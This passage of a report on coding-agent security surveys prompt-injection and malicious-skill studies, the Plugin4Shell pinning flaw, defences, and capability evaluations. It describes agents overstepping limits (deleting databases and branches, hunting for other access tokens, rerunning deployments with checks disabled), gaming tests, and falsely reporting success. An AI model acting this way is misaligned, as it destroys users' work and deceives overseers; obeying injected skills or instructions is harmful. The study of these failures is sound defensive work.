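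Zero successes in 720 attempts also does not rule out a small true success rate. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, which widens the uncertainty.

Anthropic did not influence the scenarios, and Trajectory Labs did not share them with it beforehand. The attacks had been tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Such attacks would probably transfer best to other Claude models, unless Anthropic had already trained away the weaknesses they exploit. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test did not include the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. The 5.83% rate is not for coding work alone, because it includes tasks that involved operating a browser through screenshots, on which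 OpenAI's models did worse. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

OpenAI's own figures look better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's robustness scores for the later GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. Indirect attacks are the larger problem for a coding agent because it spends most of a task reading files and tool results.

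In July 2026, OpenAI said its latest model had scored above 97% on several of its tests for developer tools and browsing, and called those tests saturated (The Hacker News, 2026). Nearly a fifth of Trajectory Labs' attacks later succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when no other defenses were in place. A model that resists nearly all of one company's attacks can evidently still be vulnerable to another's.

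### Malicious skills

A skill is a better way to attack an agent than a bug report, because the user has chosen to install it and the agent loads it as guidance. Red Hat (2026), a business software company, describes a hostile skill file as prompt injection delivered through the supply chain, from a source the user already trusts. It says no automated defence exists for the skill files in a plugin.

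*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test of whether coding agents act on malicious skills. The researchers started with 471 real-world shell commands that could serve an attack and had six language models each write a harmless-looking skill around every command, producing 2,826 skills. They ran two agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, with these skills in a controlled environment and counted how often the agents tried to execute the malicious command.

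The rate was 95.5–96.1% for Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% for Qwen Code. The ranges reflect two ways of counting ambiguous runs. Which model had written the skill made almost no difference. Across 5,629 completed runs, the agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in only 1.99%. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent just happened to overlook the malicious step or mention it without running it.

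Qwen Code also sometimes declined the step because it was unrelated to the task, which Gemini CLI never did. For commands meant to steal data, Qwen Code's rate fell to 38.5%, while Gemini CLI's stayed at 95.5%. An agent that keeps to what the user asked for may be able to avoid an attack without recognising it.

The figure for Qwen Code is the less certain of the two. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and on Qwen Code's runs they agreed with one another no better than chance, although the panel's final labels matched human ones well. The study leaves out Claude Code and Codex because the researchers tested the agents available at Transurban, the toll-road company where two of the researchers work. Other evidence suggests that the weakness extends beyond these two products. Chen and colleagues, whose tests appear in the previous section, found that attacks through skills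 were far more effective than attacks through surrounding content such as emails. Maloyan and Namiot cite an earlier test in which malicious instruction files in AI code editors succeeded 41–84% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal.

All the skills in the August study were malicious, so its rates apply after a developer has installed a malicious skill. Few public skills appear to be malicious. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. They also cite an industry study that found critical security flaws in 13.4% of the skills in one registry, but those flaws include careless work as well as attacks.

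Besides using public registries, developers at Transurban copy skills from open-source projects and colleagues' repositories. Yang and colleagues say these copied files rarely go through the checks that companies apply to other software.

### Plugin4Shell and the limits of pinning

A plugin that was safe when a company reviewed it can become harmful after an update. Marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning, which means recording the exact version a reviewer approved so that agents install only that version.

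In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that this safeguard had failed in four widely used coding agents. The flaw, which AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes, was a missing integrity check. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not verify that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and that code would run on the user's machine without a click or a permission prompt. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported how each company had responded by 21 September:

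| Product | Fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product |

To fix this, the agent only has to compare the plugin it downloaded with the pinned version and stop if they differ. AIR says marketplaces can't fully solve the problem for their users, because the check has to happen inside the agent. Developers therefore have to update the agent, and reviewing plugins more carefully wouldn't have helped.

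AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says in its disclosure that customers of both were safe. It also says the flaw exposed millions of agents, but that figure counts possible targets, not victims. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI do support its account of the flaw. An attacker needed control of a plugin that people already used. AIR reports that this is achievable, citing its earlier research on 925 skills that others could take over, or had taken over, through the repositories behind them.

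Plugin4Shell didn't depend on fooling a model. An agent with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have installed the substituted code just the same.

*Agent Plugins 1.0* (2026) describes a shared format that lets one plugin work in six products, including Cursor, VS Code and Codex. A malicious plugin can therefore reach users of all six. The standard provides no way to verify that a plugin comes from its claimed author and doesn't require products to run plugin code in a sandbox, so a plugin's safety depends on which protections each company adds.

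### Tools that change after approval

Pinning works only for code that the user downloads. Many MCP servers run on someone else's computers, and the operator can change what they do at any time.

Anthropic distinguishes between local and remote tools because a remote tool's behaviour can change after a team approves it. A team can read a local tool's code and keep the same version for as long as it likes. With a remote tool, the team can only review how the service behaves that day. If the operator later turns malicious or an attacker takes over the server, the approval remains in place.

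Red Hat notes that changing a server's responses requires no change to the files in the user's project, so it triggers neither a code review nor an automated test. The responses can change even when a plugin names a fixed server address and therefore looks pinned.

The change can affect a tool's description as well as its results. The harness gives the model a description of every available tool. An attacker can put instructions there, and the model may read them before it calls the tool. Maloyan and Namiot describe a proposed extension to the protocol that would give each tool a verified identity and a fixed version, so that a client could notice a changed definition. The extension would help less against a server that keeps its definition but starts returning hostile data.

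Anthropic continues to review connectors after listing them in its directory. It advises users to treat any other remote tool as untrusted and to test it first with fake data, in an environment where it could do little harm. Such a test can expose a tool that is already malicious, but it can't show whether a tool will become malicious later.

### Hardening the model

Developers have three main ways to reduce the risk from hostile text. They can train the model to ignore injected instructions, detect those instructions before the model acts on them, or keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. Jha and colleagues found that most published defences depend on a model's judgement, and that most address a single threat.

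Training against these attacks usually starts with a ranking of the sources that give a model instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that these instructions may come from safety policies, the product's developer, the user and material the model finds online. OpenAI trains its models to follow the most trusted source when instructions conflict, so a sentence in a web page should not override the user's request.

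OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it keeps separate from the models it releases. OpenAI first trained GPT-Red to break a range of models, then used the attacks it produced to train GPT-5.6. The Hacker News reported that one type of direct attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already found that attack, and training offers less assurance against attacks that nobody has yet tried.

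The ranking also helps little when hostile text comes from a trusted source. An installed skill has the user's approval, and a prompt that an employee pastes from a phishing email has the user's full authority. Poisoned context is a different problem because a false statement about the project doesn't conflict with anything the user said.

### Detecting injected text

A detector runs alongside the model, so developers can improve it without retraining the model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a probe checks web pages, files and tool outputs for attempts to take over the model's behaviour. When it finds one, the system adds a warning to the prompt before the model reads the content. A separate automated reviewer then checks the model's proposed actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both checks to succeed.

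In the Shade results, probes prevented about 78% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. For Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the attack success rate was 0.20% with probes and 0.15% without them. This difference is probably noise, which suggests that probes add little when a model already resists nearly every attack in a test.

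Detectors may also do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Maloyan and Namiot list six detection systems, each with a reported attack success rate below 12%. When Nasr and colleagues optimised attacks against those detectors, 78–93% succeeded. Maloyan and Namiot didn't repeat these experiments, and their review is careless in places, giving the number of defences as 18 in the abstract and 12 in the introduction. But the gap between the two sets of success rates is far too large for such slips to explain. Anthropic's newer probes weren't among the six, so these results don't show that they would fail as badly.

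Even a very good detector would miss attacks that contain no instruction. It may not flag an incorrect version number or a misleading explanation of how a function works, and it cannot stop malicious code that runs outside the model.

### Isolating untrusted content

Isolation limits what hostile text can influence, even if the text misleads the model. In one design, a second agent with few permissions reads the untrusted material and passes only structured facts to the main agent, which can run commands but never reads the original text. For a bug report, these facts might be the affected file, the error message and the version number.

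Isolating the sub-agent works only if the main agent is suspicious of the facts it receives. Anthropic warns that a system may trust a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result because the output came from inside the system. An attacker who controls the sub-agent's report would then benefit from that extra trust. Isolation also doesn't verify the facts, so an attacker's false information can still reach the main agent in the correct format.

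Other designs enforce the separation in software. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL, which limits what a system may do with each piece of data, achieved provable security on 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But AgentDojo mainly covers general office and personal tasks, and the separation may be harder to apply to coding. An agent that installs a project has to let the README influence which commands it runs. Blocking that influence would prevent the agent from doing the job, but allowing it means an attacker who writes the README can influence the commands too.

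Sandboxes and network limits apply after the model has chosen an action. They can stop a hijacked agent from reading a password or contacting an unknown server, and they also work against malicious plugins if the plugin's code runs inside them. An egress allowlist, which names the destinations that commands may contact, still leaves those destinations open. If the agent may upload code to a public hosting site, an injected instruction can cause it to publish private files there.

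## Harmful actions and insecure code without an attacker

A coding agent can delete a database or leak a password even when none of the files it reads is malicious and every tool works as intended. It can also complete a task correctly but leave a security flaw in the code that may remain for years.

### From a vague request to a deleted branch

An overeager action is a harmful or out-of-scope action that an agent takes in pursuit of its task, without anyone asking for it or attacking the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term slightly more narrowly, to exclude honest mistakes. In that sense, an overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent making an honest mistake has the facts wrong, and might delete a shared resource because it mistook the resource for a test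 copy.

Harmful actions often begin with a vague request, when the agent guesses at a detail the user left out. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by a pattern in their names and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

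A blocked step can have the same effect. When a command fails, the error message often doesn't show whether something is broken or the action is deliberately restricted. One agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another reran a deployment with a preliminary check turned off after the deployment failed that check. Each would be a reasonable way to solve the problem if the agent had permission.

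Anthropic therefore instructs the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier isn't perfect (an early version missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions), but Anthropic describes three that it stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
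- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

After each block, Claude found a safer route or asked the user. Anthropic published these cases to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so one would expect them to be successes. Anthropic's incident log also includes actions that went ahead, such as deleting remote branches and uploading an engineer's GitHub token to an internal cluster.

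More capable models don't necessarily cross more boundaries. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) has 30 security-testing tasks in which an agent can reach the goal only by leaving the scope its instructions set. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on staying within scope. The comparison covers only two models from one company, and clients normally state the limits of security-testing work, while most requests to a coding agent don't state any.

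### Three incidents in live systems

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with two database deletions. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which runs an online coding service, deleted a live database and destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running a Claude Opus model, erased the production database of the company PocketOS during a migration. Jer Crane, who made the PocketOS incident public, reported that the deletion took nine seconds and happened without a confirmation prompt. The agent also erased the company's backup, which was on the same storage volume.

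Amazon disputes the cause of a third incident, which the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 and Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) retells. An engineer at Amazon's cloud business gave Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, a small bug to fix in a tool that shows customers their spending. Kiro reportedly responded by deleting the whole environment to rebuild it, and the tool was unavailable for 13 hours in one of Amazon's cloud regions in mainland China. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same outage. It also began requiring peer review for access to production systems.

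Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents, so it has an interest in blaming the agent. But the two explanations are compatible, because the agent chose a drastic solution and the role it was working under allowed it. In all three incidents, tighter access would have prevented the damage even if the model had made the same choice.

### What public reports have in common

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 harnesses, and most come from GitHub's issue pages. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, cites the total as 290 "misuse reports", which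 could suggest that all of them were accidents.

Attackers account for only a small part of the model-side failures. Prompt injection was a cause in 21 reports, while in 130 the model took an action that didn't match the user's intent. In 76 of those, it pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted to rename. In 50, it worked toward the right goal but did too much. In 27, it used a tool incorrectly. One agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is the shell's abbreviation for that directory.

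Explicit instructions didn't always help. In 38 reports the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 the harness removed it from the prompt when shortening a long conversation. A better model could fix the first problem but not the second.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded what happened in the 207 reports of harm or a demonstrated attack, leaving out cases where the facts were unknown. Overwritten files made up 44%, deletions 39%, and leaked secrets the rest. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. In 68% of cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. Users could not fully recover their losses in 40% of cases.

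The 68% figure suggests that agents often can't see the damage they do. To test this, the team built a file system that shows an agent the effects of each command and holds every change until the user accepts it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

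A much larger collection shows less severe harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* used a language model to classify 3,607 complaints users had posted online. The model labelled 43.4% of them as overeager and 17.2% as destructive. About 41% involved no real damage, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the complaints. The gap between this 3.4% and the smaller collection's 40% probably reflects what each project collected, since lost files are harder to recover from than most of the annoyances people report.

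Neither collection shows how often an agent causes harm, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. Anthropic has data on actual use, but it published rates only for sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. In May and June 2026, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, as graded by a model. The rate across all sessions must be much lower, unless the flagging system misses most of the harm.

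### How often agents exceed a harmless request

Controlled tests can measure how often harmful actions occur, because the researchers know about every run. Qu and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request and the agent can complete it without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old settings file with the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four products tested on this scenario deleted the passwords.

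A run counted as overeager if the agent took any action outside its authorised scope that changed something or read a sensitive location. The researchers judged this with fixed rules rather than a language model. They switched off the products' permission checks, so the rates show what agents attempt when nothing stops them. The table covers the three models tested in all four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
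|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The harness mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which is built to ask before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so asking first doesn't seem to have made it less useful. However, its overstepping rates exclude runs that timed out.

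Rashidi gives a different headline figure from the same study, reporting overeager actions "at rates up to 17.1%" under realistic prompting. This figure comes from a smaller experiment with 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt, one that stated what the agent had permission to do and one that didn't. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 13 (17.1%) without it. MiniMax-M2.7 reached 21.1% in the same experiment, so 17.1% isn't the maximum.

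Qu and colleagues conclude from this that a benchmark that spells out the limits no longer measures whether an agent can infer them. Developers can also use the finding, because writing a sentence about what is off limits takes little effort, but how much it helps is uncertain. The team had picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and when it also varied the wording, files and other details at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the runs that the rules had flagged were acceptable, all in one type of scenario, so the true rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table. The models are also older than the ones most developers now use.

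### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Agents also take shortcuts that satisfy a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that can't fix a bug might change the test so that it passes. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For 20 models, it reports the share of runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

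*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists what Gray Swan counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Some of what Gray Swan calls cheating is therefore the same behaviour that others call overeager.

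| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, and two Google models are more than 50 percentage points apart, so a model's maker is a poor predictor of its rate. The figures count harmless shortcuts together with destructive ones, so a rate of 62.8% doesn't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash damages something in most of its tasks. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

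Telling an agent not to cheat helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and an anti-cheating prompt increased the rate for four models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online in another UK safety evaluation.

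Cheating can spread when agents share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated 94% of the time. Teams that judge their agents only by whether the tests pass are giving them much the same instruction.

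### Code that works but isn't secure

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a page where customers can view their invoices. The agent writes the page, logs in as a test customer, sees the right invoice and reports success. But the code never checks that an invoice belongs to the person requesting it, so any customer could read everyone else's. The developer didn't mention this requirement because it seemed obvious.

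A missing check like this produces no error message, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. Security is mostly about what a program must not allow, which ordinary tests seldom cover. A developer who tests the page by using it normally won't notice the problem either, so the flaw ends up in the product.

Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications that people had built mainly by describing them to an AI. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability. This figure counts an application with one minor flaw the same as one that exposes all its users' data, and there is no matching audit of applications that people wrote themselves. Any sizeable application is likely to have at least one vulnerability, so the audit shows that this kind of software needs checking before release, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI made the software worse.

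SecureVibeBench, a benchmark in Rashidi's review, has 105 C and C++ tasks based on real vulnerabilities from the history of 41 open-source projects. A solution must pass both functional tests and security analysis. Across five coding agents and five language models, the best combination produced correct and secure solutions 23.8% of the time.

The 23.8% figure doesn't by itself support Rashidi's conclusion that the agents were more often wrong about security than right, because the other 76.2% includes solutions that didn't work at all, whether or not they were secure. The tasks are also harder than average, because each comes from a place where a human programmer once introduced a vulnerability. The result does show that a benchmark that checks only whether code works will overstate how much of an agent's code is ready to use.

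### Packages that don't exist

Most software relies on packages that other people have published, and an agent can install them with a single command. The model produces a package name by predicting what text is likely to come next, so it may combine familiar words into a plausible name that nobody has published. Jha and colleagues count such invented packages among the established risks of AI-written code.

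Usually the mistake is harmless, because the installation fails and the agent reads the error and tries something else. But an attacker who notices a name that models tend to invent can publish a malicious package under it. The installation then succeeds, and the package's code may run at once with the agent's permissions.

Agents make this more dangerous than chat assistants did. A developer using a chat assistant had to run the install command themselves, and might have looked the package up first. An agent installs the package directly. It may also add the name to the project's dependencies, so that colleagues and build servers install the same package later. Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has published it. Restricting installation to already approved packages works better. In auto mode, for example, Anthropic makes a standing exception for packages the project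 already lists, but not for a name the agent has just made up.

### Comparison with human programmers

People also write insecure code, so agents' code needs to be compared with theirs. The most quoted figures come from companies that sell tools for finding the problem. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, analysed 470 open-source pull requests in December 2025. Docker reports that it found 2.74 times as many security vulnerabilities in AI-generated code as in human-written code, and 1.7 times as many problems of all kinds. GitGuardian, which sells software that searches for leaked passwords and keys, found such secrets in about 3.2% of AI-assisted commits (saved sets of changes to a project) in 2025, against a baseline of 1.5%.

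Both comparisons may be accurate and still exaggerate the effect of AI, because people choose which tasks to give an agent. They may use one for larger changes, unfamiliar code or quick experiments, all of which would contain more flaws whoever wrote them. AI-assisted commits may also come more often from projects that connect to AI services and therefore need more keys. GitGuardian found that leaks of keys for AI services rose 81% in a year.

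A fairer test would give people and agents the same tasks. An earlier user study, which Jha and colleagues mention, found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about its security. But assistants then only suggested code, while current agents use far better models and can test what they write. The finding about confidence may be more likely to still hold than the finding about code, since agents now explain their work more fluently than the early assistants did. No comparison here gives current agents and human programmers the same work, so the evidence supports treating AI-written code as at least as risky as a colleague's but does not quantify the difference.

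### Automated code review and its limits

Agents produce code faster than people can read it, and the usual solution is to have another model review it first. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and OpenAI was using it on all its own pull requests. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code. In tests with GPT-5, a reviewer with this access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

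OpenAI deliberately made the reviewer miss some problems. Developers ignore a tool that bothers them with false alarms, so the team wanted a comment to appear only when its expected value was positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct review comment saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves 34 minutes on average. At 20%, it loses 14 minutes on average, so the reviewer should not post it. Security flaws can change this result because missing one may do much more damage. If catching a flaw would save 1,000 minutes, a comment with only a 5% chance of being right still saves 21 minutes on average. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs could therefore leave out useful security comments. OpenAI lets teams adjust this trade-off in their instruction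 files.

The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. This modest difference could have several causes, including less useful comments and less attentive authors. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when the team limited its computing budget. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code, so the reviewer may miss the same problems that Codex missed when writing it.

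The known bugs in those tests came from comments that an earlier reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so the tests also can't measure how often the reviewer misses flaws that both had overlooked. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Their figures are a year old and come from the company that sells the product, and newer models may well do better.

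When several agents share a record of their work, rejecting one agent's bad change may not stop the others from copying it, because they can still see how it was done. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

Review can even cause the overreach it should catch. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which one model, the reviewer, checks an agent's work and another, the critic, challenges the review. One task asked for a new option in astropy, a software library for astronomers. An agent working alone solved it with 24 lines that passed the hidden tests. When the system included review, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a related function separately, and the critic didn't flag this as outside the request. The agent then added the extra function and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line change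 failed the tests.

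## How capability evaluations of coding agents are structured

Before releasing a model, AI developers use capability evaluations to test how much harm it could do, either through misuse or on its own. These evaluations measure what a model or agent can do at its best. The results help developers decide which safeguards the model needs, who may use it and whether to release it.

### Two early evaluations of Codex

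OpenAI has used the name Codex for two very different products, the first of which was a model that only suggested code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced that model and included a short hazard analysis. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) described the method in full in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*.

In hazard analysis, a standard technique for safety-critical systems, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, then judge how severe and how likely each one is. They normally start with a good idea of what the system can do, but nobody had that for a language model that wrote code. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore tested Codex's abilities first, with experts interpreting the output. Codex did fairly well with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed at programs whose parts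 run at the same time.

The team then rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and used the test results to estimate its probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Each pair of ratings leads to a decision. The table shows three of the team's examples.

| Hazard | Rating and decision | Some of the proposed controls | Rating and decision with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
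| People use Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | Limits on how much people can use it | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that is biased against a group | 2B: unacceptable | Usage policies, blocked completions | 2C: senior management decides |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has some | 2B: unacceptable | Security tools, targeted training | 2C: senior management decides |

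The weapons hazard counted as improbable only because Codex could do little beyond short, tightly specified tasks. If a better model raised the probability two steps, from improbable to occasional, the hazard would become unacceptable under the same scheme. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore called for continuous evaluation. They had little data on real harm, so the ratings are expert estimates, and some are hard to follow. For instance, they treat usage limits as making the weapons hazard less severe, when one would expect the limits to make it less likely.

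The second Codex, released in May 2025, was an agent that worked in a cloud container. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers four risks specific to this product:

- **Harmful requests.** The model refused 97% of machine-generated malware tasks and 98% of a set that OpenAI's policy experts had prepared.
- **Prompt injection.** It ignored 98% of injected instructions.
- **False claims of success.** On tasks it couldn't complete, it originally admitted this 15% of the time. Training raised the figure to 85%.
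- **Coding mistakes.** OpenAI gave no score and relied on the container, a log of the agent's actions and the user's review.

OpenAI did not repeat its full tests for dangerous capabilities on Codex. The model was a version of o3 with similar scores on coding benchmarks, so the company relied on its earlier assessment of o3 and concluded that Codex fell below its High threshold in every category it tracked.

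Much of this safety case depended on where the agent ran. The container had no internet access while the agent worked, so a hijacked agent couldn't send the user's code to an outside server. OpenAI noted that an agent on the user's own computer could also delete local data or misconfigure the machine. A reader could have learned little about an agent running there from the test scores.

### Harm scenarios and reported misuse

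A modern evaluation starts with a harm scenario: who might misuse the model and what damage they might do. Cyberattacks are one of the main scenarios for coding agents, partly because people have already used agents for them. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work in the second campaign, with people making a few key decisions.

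Both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders can check little of them. But they give evaluators reason to test whether an agent could let one criminal do the work of a team and whether it could carry out most of an attack without guidance.

Critical is the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it if, with suitable tools and access, it could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, and to GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November.

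### Skills and tasks

Evaluators break a harm scenario into the skills it requires. To attack a well-protected network on its own, an agent would have to find a flaw, write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) and combine several such steps into a complete attack. A model may have only some of these skills. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, could find flaws and write parts of exploits but couldn't complete an attack on a well-protected target, so OpenAI rated the model High instead of Critical.

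The tests of the newer models cover different parts of this sequence:

| Test | Skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploiting a flaw that the tester specifies | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4%; GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% |
| Known Linux flaws | Reproducing and exploiting flaws in real software | GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 and exploited 948 of them |
| Firefox | Finding flaws nobody has reported | GPT-6 Cyber found 81 that Mozilla rated high severity |
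| Zero Energy | Carrying out a complete attack on a simulated company | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs |

The ExploitGym score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and the GPT-6 Cyber results come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI ran all of these tests except Zero Energy, which belongs to the UK government's AI Security Institute.

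Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network where people or models can practise attacks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute built the network with no intentional way in, designed it with likely attacks in mind and put the design through a security review. A model therefore has to find weaknesses that the designers missed. This makes the test more realistic than the common kind with a planted flaw, but its difficulty depends on how well the institute secured the network.

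### Tools and effort

An evaluation also has to specify what the model can use and how long it can try. The AI Security Institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. GPT-6.2 Astra received no human help. Its fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

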